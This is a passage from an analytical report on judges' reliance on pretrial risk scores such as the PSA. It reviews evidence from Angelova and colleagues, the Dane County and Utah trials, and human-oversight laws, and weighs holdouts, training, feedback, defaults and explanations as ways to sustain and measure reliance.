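The second failure rate is hard to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with scores at or below some cutoff, judges who release 70% see 12% of the people they release fail, while the failure rate is 13% for judges who release 80% and 14% for judges who release 90%. If we extend the line to a judge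 who releases everyone in the group, we get an estimate of about 15% for the failure rate if the algorithm released everyone up to that cutoff. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cutoffs to match the release rates of different judges.

Unlike many studies that compare judges, this method allows some judges to be better than others at spotting risk. It does assume that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they tried curves with different shapes, and when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated the best and worst cases for everyone else.

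On average, judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. For every 1,000 people released, 24 more missed court or were arrested again. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The objection about multiple aims also applies here, but it is weaker than in New York because this city's judges may by law consider only facts that bear on the risk of failure. The results were also similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each failure by its cost to society. A 2022 draft by Angelova and colleagues found no sign that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Compared with the algorithm, these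 judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk, while the more accurate judges generally narrowed it.

The comparison assumes that every detention does equal harm. A judge who released riskier parents of young children and detained safer people without dependants would look like a poor judge of risk, whether or not the law allowed judges to consider dependants. This seems unlikely to explain why most judges' results were as bad as random, but it could explain some of the shortfall.

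### What the better judges did differently

The more accurate judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, and were spread evenly from strict to lenient. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues found that both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator therefore could not have used override rates alone to tell which group a judge belonged to.

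The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The more accurate judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The less accurate judges did worse than their imitation, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their usual rules to the recorded facts alone.

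Several habits contributed to the difference in accuracy between judges. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also set money bail more often, which can free a risky defendant who has cash and hold a safe one who has none. The more accurate judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental health problems. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about setting money bail, the more accurate ones put far more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less accurate ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

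The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low scores. Failure rates did not detectably change, so the extra detentions did not make their decisions more accurate.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on judges' habits suggestive. In the mid-Atlantic city, the less accurate judges set money bail more often. If the same is true in Kentucky, there is some reason to worry about the decline there, because judges went back to setting cash bail. But this doesn't show that Kentucky's overrides were poor, and no one seems to have compared Kentucky's judges with a score at the same release rate.

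Angelova and colleagues cite studies of other professions with similar results. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse hires. Many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than if they had chosen patients at random. However, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other people, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

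### The randomised trial in Dane County

The judges Angelova and colleagues studied all had a score, so the findings can't show whether seeing it helped. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, can show this because staff supplied the PSA in only a random half of first hearings. In those hearings, the prosecutor and defence lawyer saw it too, so the results include any effect on what they said. Researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

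Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that showing judges the PSA moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The table shows decisions for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

| Decision | PSA shown | PSA withheld |
|---|---|---|
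| Signature bond (no money down) | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

In these cases, the PSA mostly replaced signature bonds with small amounts of cash bail. At lower scores, it generally made cash bail less common.

Giving the court the PSA did not measurably change what happened to defendants. When the court had the PSA, 28% of defendants had a new arrest before their case ended, compared with 27% when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

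They offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The PSA may have predicted somewhat better than this comparison suggests, because the court may have kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, where they could not miss a hearing.

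The second explanation is that bail hardly affected behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would fail on a signature bond but behave if the court set a low cash bail. The rest would do the same either way. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented few failures by changing bail decisions, and a judge who ignored the score would have caused few extra ones.

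### The judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used interim data from the trial to ask which way of deciding makes the fewest errors. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

They count two kinds of error. A risky release is a signature bond for someone who then has a new arrest. An unnecessary bail order is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The overall cost of a way of deciding is

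share of risky releases + *w* × share of unnecessary bail orders,

where *w* is how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a risky release.

Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly reduce either kind of error, overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. In their first analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues had found tentative signs that the PSA might help the judge avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

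The judge made the decision at every hearing in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out the PSA's errors from the cases where its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. When staff withheld the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the recommendation was cash bail, and we know how these people behaved. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the recommendation was a signature bond, and we don't know how they would have behaved without cash bail. The researchers therefore calculated a range for the PSA's errors, from the best case to the worst.

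That range is still informative, as a rough calculation shows. About a quarter of all the defendants had a new arrest. If the same was true of the 195 people the judge released but for whom the PSA recommended bail, following the PSA would have meant about 146 unnecessary bail orders. Even if all 89 of the judge's own bail orders were unnecessary, following the PSA alone would have led to 57 more unnecessary orders than the judge made, out of 943 cases.

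Whether the judge was better overall depends on *w*, which is how many times as bad an unnecessary bail order is as a risky release. For new arrests, the judge alone clearly did better than the PSA alone if *w* is at least 1.78. At lower values the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA did not clearly do better at any value between 0.01 and 100. In the 2024 version of the paper, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent offences. So someone who thinks a violent offence is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail order (*w* = 0.1) gets no clear answer.

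Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the PSA and found only a small group, people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and a new arrest. Even an ideal rule for when to show the PSA reduced errors by only about one percentage point. They then gave each defendant's PSA inputs to Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's best. It also recommended many more unnecessary bail orders than the judge made, but this is little evidence of what a current model, or one with the whole case file, would do.

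Dane County's results may not conflict with those from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat nine in ten judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the county's actual recommendations. In the cases where staff withheld the PSA, those recommendations called for cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge set it in 25.2% of the same cases. A rule that sets bail that much more often will usually result in more unnecessary bail orders, even if it ranks defendants well. With a more lenient cutoff, the PSA might have matched the judge or done better. So the judge may have been right to override the recommendations even if the judge was no better than the score at predicting risk.

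### A stricter court in Utah

Imai and colleagues' 2026 paper covers 9,855 first arrests in a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. Judges were stricter than the PSA recommended. They made the first decision from a file, without a hearing, so they had less chance to learn facts that the score lacked. They saw the charges, a police officer's short account of the arrest, and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random group of defendants, the file also included the PSA.

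Without the PSA, judges set cash bail or ordered detention for about 80% of the people it would have recommended releasing without bail. With the PSA, they did so for about 72%. Overall, the share of defendants released without bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, far more than chance would produce in a trial of this size.

New arrests over the next two years did not clearly rise. The paper's rates for each group of decisions combine to about 16% of defendants with a new arrest when judges did not see the PSA and 17% when they did. That difference could be due to chance, but a real rise of a couple of percentage points is also possible. If Utah's judges stopped relying on the PSA, about one defendant in twenty would go back to facing cash bail or detention, with no clear gain in safety.

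### When is a fall in reliance a loss?

In the mid-Atlantic city, more overrides would probably mean more failures for most judges. If overrides rose by half and the new ones were as poor as the old, they would raise the failure rate by about 3.6 percentage points instead of 2.4. A small group of judges might do better with even more freedom. In Dane County, judges could stop reading the PSA with no measurable effect on crime, court attendance or time in jail. In Utah, the main effect would be more cash bail.

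In Kentucky, whether judges' overrides made decisions better or worse is largely a question of values. House Bill 463 increased the number of people released, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose too. Judges who went back to cash bail were partly choosing a stricter policy, and measuring how well they predicted risk can't show whether that choice was wrong. Almost anyone would object if they also became worse at choosing whom to release, but the statewide figures don't show whether they did.

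Most courts also probably lose little when they abandon risk scores, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

None of these studies tracks the quality of overrides over many years, and the overrides judges add as they rely less on a score may differ from their early ones. Judges might start by overriding only when they know something important, then do it more casually once the score becomes routine, which would make the later overrides worse. Or they might gradually learn which recommendations to distrust. Angelova and colleagues found that the more accurate judges had no more years of experience than the others, which suggests that time on the bench does not by itself teach judges to override well. But they compared different judges, so an individual judge could still have improved or declined over a decade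 of using the same score.

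## How could reliance be tracked for years, and can it be sustained?

A court needs to know how much its judges still rely on the score before it can tell whether their overrides get better or worse over time. Most evaluations end too early to show whether reliance lasts. A study of Kentucky that ended in the autumn of 2011 would have reported the rise in non-financial release but missed the later decline.

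A short evaluation can greatly overstate a score's lasting effect. Suppose a score raises the release rate by 10 percentage points on its first day, and the effect then halves every year. An evaluation of the first six months would find an average effect of about 8.5 points, but the average over five years would be only 2.8. A county that planned its jail around the early figure would expect about three times the benefit it got over those five years.

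Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more longitudinal studies, which repeat the same measurements over a long period, to find out how judges' overrides change. The only evidence of such change that they cite is the uncertain decline in Virginia.

### Laws that depend on human review

Many governments let officials use scores as long as a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Restricting solely automated decisions changes nothing for most defendants with a risk score, because a judge already decides their cases. Whether it is wise to rely on discretion depends on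 how officials use it, and Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence on that.

Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London overestimated the accuracy of a live facial recognition system threefold, and American judges often override recommendations in harmful ways. Later evidence on judges is more mixed. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions by overriding, but the judge in Dane County probably didn't. Green's criticism that legislators haven't checked whether people can do this is better supported. Legislators presumably want judges to read the score every time and override it for good reasons. But a judge who stopped reading it in the second year would also satisfy most laws requiring human oversight, as would a clerk who accepts every result.

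The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. It does not mention the opposite problem, people who stop using a system that works. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems operate. It is unclear whether this monitoring must include how much their staff rely on the systems.

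These duties do not yet apply to most of the uses discussed here. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date for many stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Agencies could use the extra 16 months to take a baseline measurement of how their staff use scores now.

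*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the act pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause the bias. The case of Poland's job centres supports the second criticism, because a warning about automation bias would not have given the clerks there more time.

Virginia's simpler law, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (Code of Virginia, 2025), requires a human to make every decision on bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and lets defendants challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. It does not require anyone to record how the decision-maker used the recommendation. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, described its aim as "preventing over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools", according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled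 with AI this session* (2025). But Virginia's judges declined most recommendations for diversion in fiscal 2016, though future tools may lead to over-reliance.

### How the average can fall when no judge changes

Suppose a court trains all its judges when it introduces a score, and seeing the score raises their release rate by 10 percentage points. Over the next few years, half of them retire. Their replacements get no training, and the score raises their release rate by only 2 points. If the old and new judges hear equal numbers of cases, the court's average effect drops from 10 points to 6. The drop comes entirely from turnover, because no individual judge's response to the score changed. Someone who saw only the court's average could conclude that judges had gone back to their old habits.

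The remedy for this court is to train new judges rather than persuade the old ones. To find that out, researchers would have to calculate the effect separately for judges who served throughout. They would need to do this even when the average looks steady, because turnover can also hide a decline, as it might at Allegheny's hotline.

A change in the mix of cases can have the same result. Suppose the score moves a judge's decisions by 10 points in misdemeanour cases and 2 points in felony cases. If misdemeanours fall from three-quarters of the judge's cases to one-quarter, the average effect falls from 8 points to 4. Kentucky's automatic release programme shifted the mix this way by taking many minor cases away from judges.

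New laws can shrink a score's average effect on decisions by removing judges' choices. Suppose the score changes decisions by 6 points on average, and the legislature then requires release in a third of cases, where the score's average effect was also 6 points. The score can no longer affect those cases, so its average effect across all cases drops to 4. Judges may still rely on it as much as before in the remaining cases.

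Changes to the instrument or its cutoff are harder to allow for, because a recommendation can change a decision only if the judge would otherwise have decided differently. If a judge would have disagreed with the old version's recommendation in 30% of cases and gives way in a third of them, the effect is 10 percentage points. If the judge would have disagreed with a new version in only 15% of cases and still gives way in a third of them, the effect falls to 5 points, even though the judge defers in the same share of disagreements.

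### A permanent comparison group

A court could separate these explanations by hiding the score from the judge and lawyers in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, say one in ten, which researchers call a holdout. Software would still calculate and store a score for every case. The gap between decisions made with and without the score would show how much judges relied on it that year, even after a crime wave or a change in the law.

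The trials in Dane County and Colorado worked this way for a limited time. With a permanent holdout, the court would record who decided each case, what that person saw and which version of the score was in use. Researchers could then compare the same judges on the same kinds of cases in the first year and the fifth. If the court adopted a new instrument, the software could continue calculating the old score so that "low risk" meant the same thing throughout. People who return to court should stay in their original group, as families did in Colorado, because otherwise a judge might remember a score that the software is now supposed to hide.

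The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose judges release 40% of defendants without the score and 45% with it. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55] / 0.05² ≈ 1,500.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the score has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point effect. A busy court could collect 3,000 cases quickly.

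Showing that the effect has halved takes far more cases. If it falls from 5 points to 2.5, the change to detect is only 2.5 points, and halving a difference quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Researchers must also compare two uncertain estimates, one early and one late, which doubles that number. The result is about 12,000 cases in each group in each period, or 49,000 in total. Dane County's trial took in about 1,900 cases a year, so the county would need about 26 years to collect that many.

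Those figures assume that the court withholds the score in half of all cases. If it withheld the score in only 10%, fewer people would go without one, but each period would need about 68,000 cases, nearly three times as many. Kentucky averaged about 147,000 cases a year during the years Stevenson studied, so it could have collected enough for each period in about six months. Smaller places would have to pool their data or accept that they could detect only a near-total collapse in reliance.

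Even a large state could learn little about individual judges from the results. For a judge with 1,000 cases a year, 100 of them unscored, the standard error of one year's estimate would be about 5 points, as large as the effect itself, so a ranking of judges by these estimates would mostly reflect chance.

A holdout only partly solves the problem of judges who learn the scoring rules. Suppose a judge's decisions at first match the recommendation in 65% of scored cases and 60% of unscored ones, and the gap later closes. The judge has probably learned to apply the scoring rules without seeing the score if both rates end up at 65%, and has probably stopped using the score if both end up at 60%. Other changes could shift both rates, though, so a large court system would benefit from having a few judges who never see scores, for comparison.

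### Is it fair to withhold a score?

The objection to a holdout is that some people lose a benefit by chance. Its strength depends on how much the score helps people. In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA did not measurably change defendants' outcomes, so withholding it would probably have done them little harm. In Utah, showing it raised the share of defendants released without bail by 5.3 percentage points. If the effect stayed that large, a holdout of 6,800 people there would leave about 360 more of them facing cash bail or detention. The objection is stronger still in child welfare, because the Colorado trial found signs that scores protected children from harm.

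A holdout experiments on defendants, but so does a state that gives every judge a score at once, and that makes the effects harder to measure. If the score does harm, or if judges stopped reading it years ago, a holdout could reveal this and save everyone else from a bad or useless policy. Chance already affects bail decisions, since similar defendants often get different results from different magistrates.

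A court could reduce the harm to defendants by withholding scores only for people close to the cutoff, where a single point decides the recommendation and the case for either action is weakest. The results would then apply only to those people. The court could also stop withholding scores for any group that clearly benefited from them. Or it could withhold nothing and, in a few randomly chosen cases, ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score. That would be fairer to defendants, but judges might then stick to their provisional decisions.

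Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that human oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. If reliance can fade within months, approval at the start isn't enough. An agency could promise to report each year on the effect of showing the score, and to seek approval again if that effect disappears.

### Training and feedback

Repeated training is the obvious remedy if judges simply forget about a score, and Goh and colleagues recommend it for New York. States may offer very little. Garrett and Monahan describe Virginia's only training on its score, two slides for new judges that briefly explained it and noted that following its recommendation was discretionary. No one seems to have tested whether refresher courses restore reliance. The best hint comes from Kentucky, where non-financial release rose again when the state changed its instrument in 2013, but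 that change involved much more than training.

Training is also unlikely to settle a disagreement about policy. Garrett and Monahan cite a review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, in which judges went against a new risk instrument's recommendation 85% of the time. Judges set bail for 98% of people charged with possessing a gun, while the instrument recommended it for about 5% of them. These judges probably know the recommendation and think it is wrong for gun cases.

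Feedback on outcomes has better experimental support, at least for improving people's predictions. In one well-known experiment, laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute this largely to the immediate feedback participants got, because people did considerably worse in studies without it. Judges can't get feedback that is as quick or complete.

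Telling judges only about individual failures could make them trust an accurate score less. A summary of outcomes for everyone a judge released would be fairer. Suppose a judge released 200 people with a forecast risk of 10%, and 24 of them missed court or committed a new offence. The forecast implied about 20 failures, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising, so the judge has no reason to distrust the score. To give some idea of how the people the judge detained might have behaved, the court could add results for similar people whom more lenient judges released.

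Garrett and Monahan warn that feedback on how often judges follow recommendations could be unfair to those whose districts have few treatment programmes.

### Written reasons

Most of the Virginia judges who answered Garrett and Monahan's survey thought that requiring judges to explain in writing why they denied a low-risk defendant an alternative sentence would lead to more alternative sentences. Most also opposed the requirement. One estimated that the explanations would take 3 to 10 minutes per case and slow down the courts.

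Explaining why they declined a recommendation would take judges little time. Virginia judges declined 1,963 recommendations for diversion in fiscal 2016. At 3 to 10 minutes each, the explanations would have taken 98 to 327 hours across the state, or about 40 minutes to two hours a year for each of its 161 circuit judges. Objections about time are stronger in bail courts, where the whole decision may take only a few minutes.

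It is less certain that requiring reasons would change decisions, since Kentucky's judges could meet a similar requirement with two words. Garrett and Monahan suggest that sentencing commissions review how convincing the reasons are. They also suggest a drop-down menu of common reasons, which would make an override even quicker but might produce more useful data. If hundreds of judges chose "no appropriate community program", the state would learn that it needed to pay for treatment and that more training on the score would achieve little.

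### Defaults

A default is stronger than advice because the recommended action happens unless someone acts to stop it. When officials receive only a forecast, their decisions may not change much. Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving computer forecasts of reoffending in 2013, and a study that Garrett and Monahan cite found that the board kept releasing roughly the same share of prisoners. The board may already have been using much of the same information as the forecasts.

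Defaults that take effort to override have a better record, though no trial has isolated their effect over several years. In Allegheny County, investigations rose under the default for the highest scores, and the increase showed no obvious early decline. New Jersey gives judges a detailed framework that turns PSA scores into recommendations, and its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan think the framework may be one reason, but the state largely stopped using money bail at the same time.

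Kentucky's 2011 law set a default that a judge could override with a brief remark on the phone. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court tried closer supervision, issuing a rule that required the pretrial agency to report regularly to the chief justice on how judges used the scores. Such reports could show whether judges' decisions agree with the scores less often over time, but detecting a fall in reliance would also require a holdout.

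### Explanations

Judges might keep using a score if they understood the reasons for it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested this in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) with eight sitting judges from two states that use the PSA. The judges, who had 3 to 26.5 years on the bench, thought aloud as they worked through invented cases based on real ones from Iowa. After reaching a decision, they saw a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. For the shoplifting defendant in the earlier example, it might show what the recommendation would be without the missed court date.

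These explanations are meant to show how sensitive the recommendation is to particular facts. If removing one old conviction would change the recommendation from detention to release, a judge might look more closely at that conviction. None of the eight judges changed a decision because of the explanations. At first they mistook the hypothetical facts for real changes in the defendant's record. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations because they saw their job as judging the person in front of them. Coaching on how to use the explanations did not help.

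Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but not what they would decide if the defendant had lived a different life. The judges in the study completed only about 35 cases in total, an average of 4.4 each, and other kinds of explanation might work better. But they already used the PSA in their courts, which makes the study more relevant than most experiments with laypeople.

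Explanations can also make people trust an algorithm's advice more even when it is wrong, as experiments cited by Yacoby and colleagues found.

### When pressure to comply works too well

Any remedy strong enough to keep judges using a score could also stop them from questioning it. Suppose a score's recommendations are right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The judges override 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 240 of the right ones, so they agree with the score in 70% of cases and make 280 mistakes. The chief judge then demands more agreement, and it rises to 90%. Mistakes fall to 180 because the judges now override only 90 of the right recommendations, but they also override only 10 of the wrong ones.

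However, the judges now accept 90 wrong recommendations instead of 40. They make 150 fewer needless overrides but miss 50 more errors. If missing an error is more than three times as harmful as a needless override, the pressure has made things worse. In child welfare, where the error might be a low score for a child in danger, many people would say that missing it is at least that harmful.

People can also accept advice uncritically without pressure from superiors. For the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants followed the advice just as often whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. They weren't necessarily careless, since bias is hard to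 spot one recommendation at a time, but their oversight did not filter out the unfair advice.

Officials under pressure may also appear to comply without relying on the scores. Garrett and Monahan cite a national survey in which about half of probation and parole officers filled in their risk tools but often made decisions that didn't match the results. Stricter enforcement might push such officers to adjust the answers until the result matches their own judgment, as some Polish clerks did. The agreement rate would then rise while the scores became less accurate.

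A target for agreement is therefore a poor way to sustain reliance. An agency could instead test whether its staff can tell good recommendations from bad ones. During training, it could give them old case files with known outcomes, some with the correct score and some with a score that the trainers had raised or lowered. Staff who override the altered scores much more often than the correct ones are still checking the scores. Staff who accept both equally often are either not reading the score or not questioning it. The trainers could find out which by showing some of them the same files without a score.
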